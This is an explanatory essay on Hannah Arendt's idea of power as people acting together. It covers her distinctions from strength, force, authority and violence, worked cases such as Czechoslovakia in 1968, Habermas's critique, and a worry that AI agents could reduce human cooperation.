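# Hannah Arendt's concept of power as acting together, and AI that replaces human cooperation

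## What worry about AI does Arendt's idea of power express?

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-born political thinker who spent the second half of her life in New York. Outside universities, people know her mostly for her study of totalitarian rule and her report on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, but political theorists also know her for an unusual account of power. Arendt used the word "power" for people's ability to act together, whereas in ordinary speech and most political theory it means the ability to make other people do what one wants. In *On Violence*, Arendt (1970) wrote that power belongs to a group, never to a single person, and "only so long as the group keeps together". A politician who is "in power" is someone whom a number of people have empowered to act in their name, and who loses that power when the group is gone.

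Arendt's account of power bears on artificial intelligence because AI systems now do alone many things that people used to have to do together. If power exists only between people who act together, and not in individuals, a machine that makes each person more capable could still leave the group with less power than before. In *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, Ohly (2024) uses Arendt's vocabulary to describe the fear that generative AI could take action away from humans. "Action" is a technical term in Arendt's work, and it is hard to understand without the events she had in mind.

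### The events she was answering

Arendt came from a German-Jewish family and studied philosophy with Martin Heidegger, Edmund Husserl and Karl Jaspers. She fled Germany in 1933, worked for Jewish refugee organizations in Paris and reached New York in 1941. *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), her book on the Nazi and Stalinist regimes, made her well known. She regarded the camps as the central institution of both regimes and thought that forced labor did not explain them. *Hannah Arendt*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarizes her view of the camps as laboratories for reducing an infinite variety of people to interchangeable bundles of reactions without spontaneity. Both movements had drawn their followers from uprooted and lonely masses.

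She drew on that link between loneliness and domination again when she wrote about power. In *The Human Condition*, Arendt (1958) credits the French philosopher Montesquieu with discovering that tyranny rests on isolation. The tyrant is isolated from his subjects, and fear and suspicion isolate the subjects from each other, so they cannot act together against him or for any other purpose.

From revolutions she drew a more hopeful lesson. The Hungarian uprising of 1956 broke out while she was working on *The Human Condition*, and the political theorist Margaret Canovan, in her introduction to the book's second edition, describes Arendt as an enthusiastic observer of the citizens' councils that sprang up during it. *On Revolution* (1963) compares the American and French cases. Governments have always had overwhelmingly more weapons than the people they govern, and yet some revolutions succeed.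 Arendt thought the command view of power could not explain this. (Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolt within weeks. She never denied that violence can destroy power, only that it can create any.)

Arendt wrote *On Violence* in response to the protests of the 1960s. The American student movement had begun with nonviolence and used it very successfully in the struggle for civil rights, but by the end of the decade Arendt saw the supporters of nonviolence on the defensive. Some militants were quoting Mao Zedong's sentence that power grows out of the barrel of a gun, and Jean-Paul Sartre had written a preface that praised killing as a way for the colonized to become free. Arendt objected partly because she thought these revolutionaries had unknowingly adopted their opponents' idea of power.

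### Power as command, and an older alternative

Arendt quoted authors who agreed on little else to show how widely theorists shared that idea. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills wrote that "the ultimate kind of power is violence". The German sociologist Max Weber saw power wherever someone has the chance to assert his own will against the resistance of others, and he defined the state as the rule of men over men by means of legitimate, or allegedly legitimate, violence. Bertrand de Jouvenel, whose treatise *Power* she thought the most interesting recent one, wrote, "To command and to be obeyed: without that, there is no Power".

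If they are right that the essence of power is effective command, Arendt argues, then no power is greater than that of a gun, and it becomes hard to say how a policeman's order differs from a gunman's. She took the comparison from Alexander Passerin d'Entrèves, the only author she knew who had seen that the distinction between power and violence matters. He more or less answered that the policeman's force is lawful, defining power as "institutionalized" force. Arendt replied that this merely turned power into a milder sort of violence.

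This is perhaps a little hasty, at least as a reply to Weber. If a state depends on its violence being accepted as legitimate, then it already depends partly on its subjects' opinion, which is close to Arendt's own point.

Arendt took the command view of power seriously. It fits the absolute monarchies that Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes defended, and the Greek habit of classifying governments by whether one person, a few, the best or the many rule. The religious picture of law as God's commandments strengthened it, and so did modern theories of an inborn instinct to dominate. Against those theories, she argued that Greek citizens kept slaves so that they could leave the household and spend their time among equals. If giving orders were the greatest pleasure in life, they would have stayed at home. She also added a modern form of government to the Greek list, bureaucracy, which she called "rule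 by Nobody". In an intricate system of offices, no one is responsible for what happens, and she judged this the most tyrannical form of all because there is nobody left to ask for an explanation.

In the older alternative, Athenians called their constitution an *isonomy*, roughly equality under law, and Romans called theirs a *civitas*, a body of citizens. Neither term refers to a ruler. Eighteenth-century revolutionaries returned to these models when they tried to found republics in which the law would rest on the power of the people. They still spoke of obedience to the laws, "unhappily" in Arendt's view, because they meant support, the continuing consent of citizens to laws they had agreed to. On this view, institutions embody the people's power, and they "petrify and decay" once people stop upholding them.

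Support can be withheld or bargained over, which makes it less reliable than the obedience a robber gets with a knife. But every government needs some of it. Arendt could cite even Jouvenel on this point, since he had observed that a king, being only one man, needs the general support of society more than any other form of government does. Her contemporary example was France in May 1968, when students set out to challenge a rigid university system and were astonished to see the authority of the whole government begin to break down. President de Gaulle traveled to Germany to see his generals and won them over with concessions. "If commands had been enough," she remarked, "he would never have had to leave Paris."

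### Labor, work and action

The theory of human activity behind these ideas comes from *The Human Condition*, where Arendt divides what people do into labor, work and action. Labor keeps bodies alive, and its products soon disappear, as a loaf of bread does in about a day. Work makes the durable things that people live among, such as a table that may outlast several generations of owners. Action is beginning something new among other people through words and deeds, as the Hungarians did, for example, when they set up councils in 1956. Action leaves no object behind, so it disappears even faster than bread unless somebody remembers it and tells the story.

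Of labor, work and action, only action goes on directly between people, without material things as an intermediary. It therefore depends on what Arendt calls plurality, which means that people are equal enough to understand one another, yet each is unlike anyone who has ever lived. Their equality makes speech possible, and their differences make it necessary, because people who were all the same would need only signals for hunger and fear. Natality is her word for the capacity to begin something new, which she roots in the fact of being born. The space of appearance is the public setting that arises whenever people speak and act before one another. It can be a parliament, a town meeting or a street, because people create the space by their activity.

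Power keeps the space of appearance open, and neither can be stored. Weapons can be kept until someone needs them, but power "springs up between men when they act together" and is gone as soon as they part. Arendt says that the space of appearance disappears when people scatter, as after the destruction of a city, and also when the activities themselves stop. The second case matters a great deal for AI, since people could go on living side by side in perfect safety and still lose their power because they no longer did anything together.

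Arendt is less clear about how many people power requires. In *On Violence*, she says power always needs numbers. Twelve years earlier, she had called it astonishingly independent of them, since a small, well-organized group can rule a large empire almost indefinitely. The two statements are compatible if power depends on organization, which draws partly on numbers, but she does not say this explicitly.

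In the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt predicted that automation would empty the factories within a few decades. The prospect frightened her mainly because modern society had come to treat every activity as a way of making a living, and was about to be freed from labor when it no longer knew of anything better to do. In her argument, machines take over labor but not action, and the problem is that people have forgotten how to act. Today's worry extends to machines that also do some of the talking and arranging.

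The political theorist Peter Levine also finds this worry anticipated in Arendt. In *the worlds we can lose when intelligence becomes artificial*, he quotes her remark that people might one day "need artificial machines to do our thinking and speaking". Arendt was discussing modern physics rather than AI. Scientists can state its results in mathematics but can no longer put them into ordinary speech. Her reason for concern also applies to AI. She held that matters become political as soon as speech is at stake, because people make sense of what they do by talking with each other.

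### AI agents in late 2026

AI agents are systems that carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision, and they have begun to act as go-betweens for organizations. The advisory firm WTW uses them to pass employees' benefits choices to 160 outside vendors, though humans still sign off (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Agents Run WTW’s Benefits Machine. Humans Still Sign Off*). They do not yet replace a whole colleague. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks from their own research group, and the best two averaged 65 percent. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the group's standard for employees. In public administration, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) lists permits, benefits claims and document checks among the agents' jobs. The United Arab Emirates wants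 agents to transform half of its government operations within two years (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). An IT manager at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts and wanted the tools to do the work and report back, while a Customs adviser at the same event favored keeping the human (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents at the US patent office, wants to give examiners agents and thinks this can shorten reviews to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*).

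*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) discusses software that speaks for citizens in political debate, an idea that predates the technology it needs. In one version, called "augmented democracy", each citizen has a digital twin that takes part on their behalf.

One could reply that none of this affects power in Arendt's sense. She insisted that action, unlike labor, is not forced on people by necessity and, unlike work, is not prompted by usefulness. If AI removes the practical need to cooperate, the cooperation that remains should be freely chosen, which is the kind she admired. The Greek citizens she described could enter public life because other people did their household labor.

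But she also held that most speech and action is about some practical interest that lies between people and ties them to each other. Suppose a city plans a road through a neighborhood. Today the residents who object have to find one another, divide up the reading, argue over what to ask for and choose someone to speak. With a good AI agent, each of them could file an expert objection alone by the evening. The city would receive five hundred well-argued letters. The residents would still be able to organize, but they might never meet, because objecting would no longer give them a reason to.

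Arendt thought that people could be skilled and still powerless. She wrote that the arts and crafts may flourish under a tyrant benevolent enough to leave his subjects alone, even though those subjects have lost the capacity to act and speak together. The road example has no tyrant, and the residents are free to meet whenever they like, so it is unclear whether her diagnosis applies to them. The worry is that if AI makes each person more capable but removes the need to cooperate, people may lose the power that exists only between them.

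## How does Arendt separate power from strength, force, authority and violence?

In a few pages of *On Violence*, Arendt defines power, strength, force, authority and violence separately. She complained that political scientists used the five words interchangeably. They took the main question of politics to be who rules whom, so all five looked to them like ways of ruling. An earlier version of the essay, *Reflections on Violence* in The New York Review of Books (1969), had a sixth term, "might", which she left out of the book. An AI agent that lets a resident file an expert objection alone adds to what Arendt would call the resident's strength, but not to power.

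### The five definitions

Power, for Arendt, is the ability to act in concert, and it belongs to the group. Strength belongs to a single person or object. It may show itself in a contest with others, but it does not depend on them. Arendt thought that people who speak of a "powerful personality" are using a metaphor and mean a strong one. Enough people together can overpower even the strongest person, and groups often combine for no other reason. Arendt thought this happens because a group's power turns by its nature against anyone who does not need the group. Writers from Plato to Nietzsche had attributed it to the envy of the weak, a psychological explanation that she thought missed the point.

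Power in Arendt's sense is not always admirable. In *The Human Condition*, she says that strength withstands violence better than it withstands power. A strong person who faces violence can fight and die, or withdraw and endure it, and stays whole either way. A group can do more damage by using cliques and pressure to push aside able people in favor of those "who know nothing and can do nothing", and she describes mob rule as an attempt to put power in the place of strength. Unlike strength, power can also be divided without being reduced. Institutions that check each other may produce more power between them, as long as they do not reach a stalemate.

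Force differs from the other terms because nobody owns it. In everyday speech the word is a near-synonym for violence, but Arendt wanted to reserve it for the "forces of nature" and the "force of circumstances", meaning the energy that physical or social movements release. In her earlier book, *The Human Condition*, she had used "force" to mean roughly coercion. There, one man alone can exert force against his fellow men, and a few can monopolize it by getting hold of the means of violence. Tyranny, in that book, combines force with powerlessness.

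People obey authority without question, so nobody has to coerce or persuade them. Authority can belong to a person, such as a parent or teacher, or to an office. A Catholic priest can give valid absolution while drunk because his authority comes from the priesthood. A father can lose his authority either by beating his child, as a tyrant would, or by starting to argue with the child as an equal. Authority depends on respect, so contempt is the greatest threat to it and laughter is the surest way to undermine it.

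Arendt takes her example of failed authority from a *New York Times* report of January 4, 1969. The doors on a New York subway train had stopped working, and the passengers refused when the transit authorities asked them to get off. The line shut down for four hours, involving more than fifty thousand people. Authority in this everyday form is only a readiness to do what the staff ask without first hearing the reasons, and it was missing on that train. The passengers' refusal was not necessarily an instance of power, because people can stay in their seats at the same time without acting together. Nothing in Arendt's account suggests that these passengers had agreed on anything.

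She saw a more serious version in the universities. A university rests on authority, so once the students at Berkeley stopped respecting the administrators, the administrators had little to rely on except the police. The students did have power, which Arendt attributed simply to their superior numbers.

Violence, finally, needs implements. It is closest to strength, because weapons, like all tools, multiply their user's strength. At the last stage of their development they can replace it, since launching a missile takes hardly any strength.

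Arendt admitted that these five things hardly ever occur separately. To an individual citizen, the organized power of a community usually looks like authority and demands instant recognition, and she thought no society could function otherwise. Governments nearly always combine power with violence. This raises the question of whether her definitions describe anything or only prescribe how to use the words. Bernstein (2011), in *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power*, concedes that they look arbitrary at first, since they match neither ordinary usage nor that of political theorists. He defends them by showing how they connect to the rest of her thought. For example, if politics consists of people meeting as equals and trying to persuade each other, power cannot be something one of them holds over the others.

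Arndt (2019), in *Rethinking the Classical Legacy*, goes further and argues that Arendt was distilling insights the words already contained, rather than stipulating definitions. Her own remark that she would "briefly yield to temptation" and offer new definitions fits poorly with this. Arndt's distinction between power over others and the power to do something is more helpful. He argues that the first always depends on the second. A leader can command only what her followers are able to do together. If they quarrel or can no longer communicate, her power shrinks, whatever her title. On this reading, Arendt can accept that some people have power over others, and needs only to show that it derives from what people can do together.

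### All against One

Arendt wrote that power at its extreme is "All against One" and violence at its extreme is "One against All". One person can take on everybody only with instruments, but everybody can overpower one person without them. A democracy without a constitution, in which the majority may do as it likes, can suppress minority rights and dissent without violence.

Arendt used the contrast to correct a common complaint of the time, that tiny unarmed minorities of students were using violence to break up lectures although large majorities had voted for normal teaching. At one German university, a single student had disrupted a lecture. She argued that a few people shouting cannot overpower several hundred, and that the majority had refused to use its power. Its members would vote for normal teaching but do no more, and by watching the shouting match with amusement they had already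 become the minority's allies. She asked her readers to imagine one or a few unarmed Jews trying to disrupt an antisemitic professor's lecture in Germany before Hitler. They would have had no chance, though they were just as few as the student hecklers. Opinion polls therefore measure power badly, since they count what people think and not what they would do about it.

### Legitimacy and justification

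Violence is a means, so it needs a future end to justify it, and the justification weakens the further off that end is. Nearly everyone accepts violence in self-defense because the danger is present and the end immediate. Power, by contrast, is not a means to anything in particular. Governments use it to carry out policies, but a group must be able to act together before it can have a policy, and the group may well outlast any purpose it sets itself. Arendt therefore thought that the question of what power is for has no good answer, just as the question of what peace is for has none.

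For Arendt, power needs legitimacy, which comes from the way the group first came together. A disastrous tax does not make the parliament that passed it illegitimate, because the parliament's legitimacy never came from results. But a police charge against people protesting the tax has to be defended by what it achieves. This is why Arendt writes that violence "can be justifiable, but it never will be legitimate".

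Bernstein, in *Violence*, points out that Arendt never worked out when violence is justified. He also objects to her claim that no one questions violence in self-defense, because governments abuse that justification, and he gives the American drone program as an example. Arendt was not a pacifist. In November 1941 she called for an army of Jewish volunteers from all over the world to fight Hitler under a Jewish flag. Her account of legitimacy is also incomplete. If getting together is what makes power legitimate, it is not obvious how she would exclude a lynch mob, which also gets together and acts in concert.

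### Why violence cannot create power

Arendt thought violence could bring about reform. Riots had won French students the most radical education bill since Napoleon, and she doubted that anyone at Columbia University would have considered accepting reforms without them. But she thought that violence was rational only for short-term goals and that it won foolish concessions as easily as sensible ones.

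Arendt claims that violence can destroy power but never create it. Her argument, spread over several pages of *On Violence*, is roughly as follows. A government has far more weapons than its opponents, but they are useful only while soldiers and police are willing to fire them. Officers cannot use weapons to guarantee that willingness, because someone would have to be willing to fire on the soldiers. It depends instead on opinion and on how many people share it. Large-scale violence therefore requires power among those who use it.

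Destroying power is much easier. It is enough to kill, jail or frighten people until they no longer dare to meet. A gun produces instant and perfect obedience, but obeying it gives people no reason to rely on one another, and fear of informers discourages them from doing so. Arendt uses "terror" for the form of government that follows when violence has destroyed all power and stays in control. Terror depends on isolation, which persists because anyone might be an informer. Such a regime eventually turns on its own supporters because it fears even their power. Arendt thought Stalin's successors gave up his methods because they saw that these would paralyze the whole country, rather than cause a revolt, which terror is good at preventing.

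### A worked case: Czechoslovakia in August 1968

Arendt's textbook case of power and violence in their pure states was the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. In the spring of 1968 Alexander Dubček, the first secretary of the Communist Party there, had begun to relax censorship and party control. At about 11 p.m. on August 20, four Warsaw Pact armies crossed the border. According to *Warsaw Pact invasion of Czechoslovakia*, an online history, 250,000 troops and 2,000 tanks entered the country that night, and the number of troops eventually reached 500,000. The tanks are the clearest instance of violence in Arendt's sense, as implements that multiplied the strength of the men inside them. (The invaders also had some power, in that they kept together and carried out their orders.)

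The Czechoslovaks put up almost no armed resistance. People tore down street signs to confuse the invaders, and some radio stations went underground and kept broadcasting for several days. A party congress met, repudiated the invasion and demanded that the invaders release the leaders they had detained. It re-elected Dubček unanimously and called a one-hour general strike for the next day, as a Hoover Institution history recounts. This power required no weapons, but the broadcasters, delegates and strikers all had to count on other people to do their part.

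Arendt wrote that an occupier in this position will immediately try to set up a "Quisling" government, named after the Norwegian who governed for the Germans in the Second World War. The occupier can use violence but needs a local base of power. The Soviet ambassador tried to form such a government at meetings in his embassy on August 22, but failed completely. Late that evening the pro-Moscow leaders met again in the office of President Ludvík Svoboda. Presumably they hoped the presidency would lend them the authority they lacked. Svoboda said he was willing to go to Moscow and negotiate for the detained leaders.

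Dubček, meanwhile, was under arrest. His strength was what he could personally withstand in detention, while his power lay with the people acting in his name at home. Force is the hardest of the five terms to apply here, but the best example may be the momentum of the reforms. The country's leaders did not intend to leave the Warsaw Pact, but Moscow could not be sure where events would lead them.

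Violence won, and the leaders came back from Moscow having accepted the occupation. The following April, the more compliant Gustáv Husák replaced Dubček. This is consistent with Arendt's view that violence wins whenever it meets power directly. She said Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre and submission if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. But she also read the invasion as a sign that Soviet power was shrinking, because she thought rulers turn to sheer violence when they are losing power. That reading is harder to assess, because the regime in Prague did collapse with little resistance, but not until 1989, two decades later.

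Hungary in 1956 is a less clear case. Arndt notes that soldiers ordered to disperse the demonstrators joined them instead, and Arendt says that arms changed hands within a few hours. She took this as the decisive evidence that control of weapons depends on power. But Stefan Auer, in Eurozine's *The lost treasure of the revolution*, complains that she made the uprising sound like a nonviolent revolution. She wrote that the few public hangings of secret police officers "were conducted with remarkable restraint and discrimination". Auer suspects that she was describing the revolution she would have liked to see.

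The aftermath poses a harder problem for her. János Kádár, a leading Hungarian communist, warned the Soviets before they invaded that communists' morale would fall to zero and that the socialist countries would lose authority. He then took over the government and held on to it for three decades, which, as Auer observes, partly disproved his prediction. From the early 1960s his regime was fairly liberal by Soviet-bloc standards, though it never stopped relying on intimidation.

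Arendt could argue that the tanks created no power and only removed Kádár's opponents, and that whatever support he later had came from his concessions. That seems right but incomplete, because he could not have made the concessions without the tanks. She is perhaps too quick to treat the violent removal of opponents as if it had no part in the power somebody builds afterwards.

### Is power only another word for action?

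A year after the defeat of the Hungarian revolution, people spontaneously stayed away from theaters, cinemas and coffee houses to mark the end of their freedom. In her essay *Totalitarian Imperialism* (1958), Arendt took this as a sign that they still had "enough strength of action left". By her later definitions, this was "power", not "strength". That raises the question of where the power had been in the meantime, when no one was acting.

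Arendt usually describes power as a potential. *The Human Condition* cites the Greek *dynamis* and the Latin *potentia*, and derives the German *Macht* from the family of *möglich* ("possible"), not from *machen* ("to make"). But a potential normally exists before anyone uses it, whereas Arendt says power exists only in its actualization, and if so, "power" looks like another name for action.

The political theorist Patchen Markell takes up this puzzle in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Power, Arrest, Dispersal* (2011). He notes that Arendt sounds like the Megarians, an ancient school that Aristotle criticized for holding that a thing has an ability only while it is using it, so that a builder who puts down his tools can no longer build. Markell's solution depends on a small difference in her wording. She says that the space of appearance disappears both when people disperse and when their activities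 stop, but she says only that power vanishes when people disperse. So power can outlast an act, although it does not exist beforehand as a reserve that explains why the act took place. It keeps people together after one of them has begun something, so that others can join in and carry it on.

Markell was writing in November 2011, when the Occupy Wall Street camp in New York was almost two months old. He thought people were wrong to talk about such protests as moments. He was struck by the persistence of the camp and of the crowds in Cairo's Tahrir Square earlier that year. The Cairo protest lasted so long that the demonstrators had to improvise ways of feeding people and disposing of waste.

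Suppose a tenants' association gets its landlord to agree to a repair in March and does not meet again until June. In April there is no meeting, and so no space of appearance, but the association still has power because a few phone calls would bring the members together if the landlord backed out. If nobody would come, the power is gone, even though the secretary still has the list of members.

Markell's reading fits Arendt's claim a page later that power keeps people together after the moment of action has passed, and that they keep power alive by staying together. This is circular, though perhaps no more so than saying that people cooperate because they trust each other and trust each other because they have cooperated. The meaning of "disperse" remains rather vague. The Hungarians who stayed at home in 1957 had physically dispersed, so the word must mean something like ceasing to count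 on one another. In *On Revolution*, Arendt names promises as a way to prevent such dispersal.

### How many people does power need?

Arendt's two books differ on whether power depends on numbers. In *On Violence*, power needs numbers of people, while violence can do without them up to a point because it has implements. Quoting *The Federalist*, Arendt adds that the strength of an opinion is proportional to the number of people who share it. In *The Human Condition*, power is largely independent of both numbers and means, since poor countries often get the better of rich ones. Arendt also warns there that large crowds incline toward despotism, whether of one person or of the majority, and she believed that the Greek city could survive only if it restricted the number of its citizens.

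The obvious way to reconcile the two books is to take "numbers" to mean the people who are organized to act together, not everyone who lives in a place. *On Violence* itself has the best example. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, but Arendt says the masters ruled because they were organized and stood by one another, not because they had superior means of coercion. If we count only people who could rely on each other, the masters may well have been the larger group.

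Arndt also argues that violent revolutions show that power depends on organization, and nonviolent ones show that organization depends on support. This support must come from the army, the police and civilian collaborators, but not necessarily from the people at large. When those groups stopped obeying in Manila in 1986 and in Prague in 1989, the regimes fell. Numbers therefore matter again, but only the number of people whose cooperation the organization needs.

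This removes most, but not all, of the conflict. If a small organized group can beat a large disorganized one, power is not simply proportional to the number of supporters, though the line from *The Federalist* suggests it is. Arendt also uses her terms inconsistently. By her own definitions, the masters had power among themselves and used violence on their slaves. But when she says that the power of a few lets them rule an empire, she is close to the command view she later attacked, unless one reads her through Arndt's distinction and takes their power over the empire to depend on what they can do together. Neither book sets a minimum number of people. Even a tyrant needs helpers, she says, "though their number may be rather restricted". How few he needs depends on his implements, which is why she made an exception for robot soldiers.

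### Rule by Nobody

Violence can deprive people of power, but so can a bureaucracy that uses none. Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because no one in it is responsible for what it does. In *The Human Condition*, she traces this kind of rule back to the household, whose head ruled the family in the name of its single interest and opinion. Modern society, she argues, expects its members to behave like one enormous family, and once they all conform, it no longer needs a head. Economists, for example, speak of the interest of society as a whole, although nobody has decided what that interest is. Rule by nobody is still "not necessarily no-rule", and it can be among the cruelest kinds of rule.

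*On Violence* explains how bureaucracy takes away power. In a fully developed bureaucracy, Arendt writes, there is nobody left to argue with, nobody to hear a grievance, and nobody "on whom the pressures of power can be exerted". The last matters most for her theory. A group usually gets what it wants from somebody who is able to give way, as de Gaulle did in 1968 when he needed his generals. Suppose a crowd gathers outside a benefits office to protest a rule. The clerk did not write the rule and cannot change it, and neither can her supervisor. The crowd may hold together and still find no one who can concede anything.

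She called this "a tyranny without a tyrant" and thought it made violence more attractive. She thought it also explained why student rebels in East and West resembled each other although their slogans conflicted. Students in the East demanded free speech as the first step toward political action, while those in the West had it and dismissed it as irrelevant because it no longer led to action. A German student, Jens Litten, called this lack of action *Praxisentzug*, which Arendt translated as "the suspension of action".

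This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her account. If every government depends on support, somebody must support a bureaucracy, yet she says that everyone under it is equally powerless. Perhaps the support is just the officials' daily cooperation. In that case they are less powerless than she says, since they could close the offices by striking together.

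## What do Habermas and the realists say her concept leaves out?

The officials in Arendt's bureaucracy keep it running by turning up for work, even if they never agreed to it or discussed it with anyone. Critics of her concept of power often start from this kind of support, which is neither free agreement nor obedience at gunpoint. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas admired the concept but thought she could not explain why people keep supporting arrangements that harm them. Political realists, who see politics mainly as conflict and control, think she overlooked the most important fact about power, that some people have it over others.

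### What Habermas took from Arendt

Habermas (1929–2026) led the second generation of the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists with roots in Marxism. He turned the school's attention to language, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* calls a "communicative turn". His dealings with Arendt were uneasy. Verovsek (2019), in *A Case of Communicative Learning?*, quotes a 1966 letter in which Habermas called her "frightfully reactionary", though at least as impressive. When they met in New York the following year, her opening remark was that he came from "this institute in Frankfurt". But in 1980 he said he had learned from her how to approach a theory of communicative action, his term for people trying to reach agreement by giving each other reasons, as opposed to strategic action, in which each person tries to succeed by influencing what the others do.

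Habermas's essay "Hannah Arendt's Communications Concept of Power" appeared in English in 1977, after Arendt's death. It begins with Weber's concept of power, in which a person has a goal and needs someone else's cooperation, which he may get by a threat, by persuasion or by cleverly arranging the other person's options. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons defined power as a society's capacity to get things done for collective goals, but Habermas thought this still made power a means to goals already fixed. Arendt started with people who do not yet have a common goal and talk until they do. In a passage quoted in Barreyro's *The purest form of communicative power*, Habermas describes power in her sense as people's ability to settle on a joint plan through "unconstrained communication".

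Habermas thought the concept had helped Arendt understand totalitarian regimes, which mobilize people after isolating them through terror and mistrust. It also suggested that parties in a mass democracy could do something similar but milder by bringing out voters who never exchange opinions. And it fit the extraordinary moments she kept returning to, such as an unarmed population facing foreign tanks.

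Kenney (1991), in *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt*, thinks Habermas had already gone wrong when he said that Arendt's word for what Weber calls power was "violence". She restricted that word to the use of implements. Habermas lists persuasion among Weber's ways of getting one's will, but Arendt saw it as the normal way citizens deal with one another. Some of the confusion may come from German, where *Gewalt* can mean violence or force. One English version of the essay uses "force" here, a word Arendt used for something else.

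### Competition for power

Habermas thought Arendt stayed too close to the Greeks and so left strategic action out of politics, as a matter for experts such as generals. Modern states have made it part of politics by admitting an opposition, letting parties and associations compete, and legalizing strikes. He also objected to her sharp line between public affairs and the economy. No modern society, he wrote, could conceivably have a politics free of social questions.

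Habermas proposed separating how power arises from how people compete for it and use it. If a party wins an election with clever advertising, the advertising explains why it won, but not why the losers hand over the ministries or why officials accept their new ministers. They do so because enough people share the conviction that elections should settle who governs. Habermas therefore agreed with Arendt about where power comes from, but unlike her, he counted the fight for office as part of politics.

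Kenney replies that Arendt never meant her distinctions to sort real events into watertight compartments. Arendt also admired competition. The Greek citizens in her account constantly tried to outdo each other in public, which is one reason she thought courage was the outstanding political virtue. She did, however, exclude from politics treating other people as objects that happen to have wills. Plot (2009), in *Communicative Action's Democratic Deficit*, goes further, arguing that strategic and communicative action are intertwined in Arendt's account and that Habermas separated them.

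In a strike, workers have to persuade each other to stop work, and then they put pressure on an employer they may have no hope of persuading. Their ability to stop work together is power in Arendt's sense. The pressure is leverage, the loss a group can impose on others by withdrawing its cooperation, and her definitions have no separate category for it. Kenney's reply shows that Arendt did not ignore conflict, but Habermas was right that she has few terms for describing how groups bargain with outsiders.

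### Blocked communication

Habermas accepted that no regime lasts unless people think it legitimate. But people have accepted many regimes that plainly worked against them, and neither weapons nor free discussion explains this. He therefore proposed the idea of structural violence, which works without weapons and without anyone noticing. It blocks the conversations in which people would otherwise form and pass on their convictions about whether a regime deserves support. People end up with illusions that produce real power because they are shared. Once institutions embody that power, someone can use it against the people it came from.

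Kenney finds the idea obscure. He asks why something should be called violence if it never appears as violence, and how anyone could detect it if it works unnoticed. He also doubts that communication is ever completely unblocked, and he thinks Arendt can explain lasting domination without the idea. On his account, a regime needs only more active support than any organized rival has, so a small group can rule while the majority stays passive. The regime can also close the places where rivals might organize. Kenney's example is the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, who used a great deal of violence but also received, by Kenney's figure, 45 percent of the vote when he lost the 1988 plebiscite.

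This explains how a regime can survive with a passive majority, but not why the majority is passive, which was closer to Habermas's question. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the British social theorist Steven Lukes discussed a case from Matthew Crenson's research on air pollution in American cities that suggests how one might investigate this. East Chicago and Gary, neighboring steel towns in Indiana, were about equally polluted. East Chicago acted against the smoke in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Gary depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, whose reputation for power kept the subject off the agenda for years without the company having to do much.

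The comparison partly answers Kenney, since it shows what people did in a similar town where the obstacle was weaker. It is not conclusive, because people in Gary may have known about the smoke and decided that the jobs were worth it. But the company's influence does not easily fit Arendt's categories. The company used no implements, so by her definition there was no violence. It was hardly authority either, unless the residents thought that the company had a right to decide about their air. Nor does it seem to be power in her sense, since the residents did not have to act in concert to keep quiet.

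### Opinion, truth and promises

Calling a shared conviction an illusion requires some way to tell it from a sound one. Habermas thought Arendt had none, because she separated opinion from truth and treated politics as a matter of opinion. He believed people can argue about whether a law is right much as they argue about facts, and that the better argument should win. But Arendt thought truth was tyrannical in politics, because a person who possesses it has no reason to keep listening. She wanted citizens to persuade each other instead. Some of her readers doubt that she was trying to settle disagreements at all. Dunn (2019), in *Plurality and the Potential for Agreement*, quotes Linda Zerilli's remark that Arendt showed a "stunning indifference" to how people should decide between competing opinions.

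Kenney responds to the charge by arguing that contact with others who see things differently protects people from ideology, which Arendt described as a single opinion that claims to know the hidden laws of history. Kenney adds that a standard of truth would protect nobody if it turned out to be ideological itself, and that someone would still have to get everyone else to believe in it.

That seems right about totalitarian ideologies but less convincing about illusions that everyone in a debate shares. The all-male parliaments of the nineteenth century argued about nearly everything, yet most of their members took it for granted that women should not vote. Habermas's standard would have helped, because it requires that everyone affected could agree. But finding out whether women agreed required asking them, which meant bringing more opinions into the debate, as Arendt would have recommended.

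Habermas's last charge was that Arendt abandoned her own account of action when she argued that promises, rather than truth, hold a group together. He thought she had retreated to the old natural-law theory in which a contract founds the state. Kenney replies that Arendt distinguished two contracts in *On Revolution* and accepted only the first. In the first, people gain power by promising each other to form a community. In the second, as in Hobbes, each person gives up power to a ruler in return for protection. *Political community and the contract* adds that she rejected Rousseau's version, in which a single general will unites the people. Jeffrey Champlin, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013), objects that Habermas overlooked the difference between a promise and a contract. A contract in Arendt's sense gives a group some structure for a while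 but leaves it flexible, and does not turn power into a kind of capital.

These replies distinguish Arendt from Hobbes well enough, but they are less effective against Habermas's underlying worry that people who share an illusion can also make each other promises. Her best answer is probably that promises are limited and need renewing, so people who see through the illusion can decline to renew them, though this doesn't help those who never see through it.

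### Did Habermas turn action into agreement?

Margaret Canovan replied to Habermas in a 1983 article, "A Case of Distorted Communication", which used one of his own phrases against him. Verovsek quotes her as saying that Habermas had taken a lesson from Arendt that was "not quite what she would have liked to teach him". Canovan attributed this to his intellectual vitality rather than ideology. David Luban had already complained in 1979 that Habermas replaced acting in concert with deliberating in concert.

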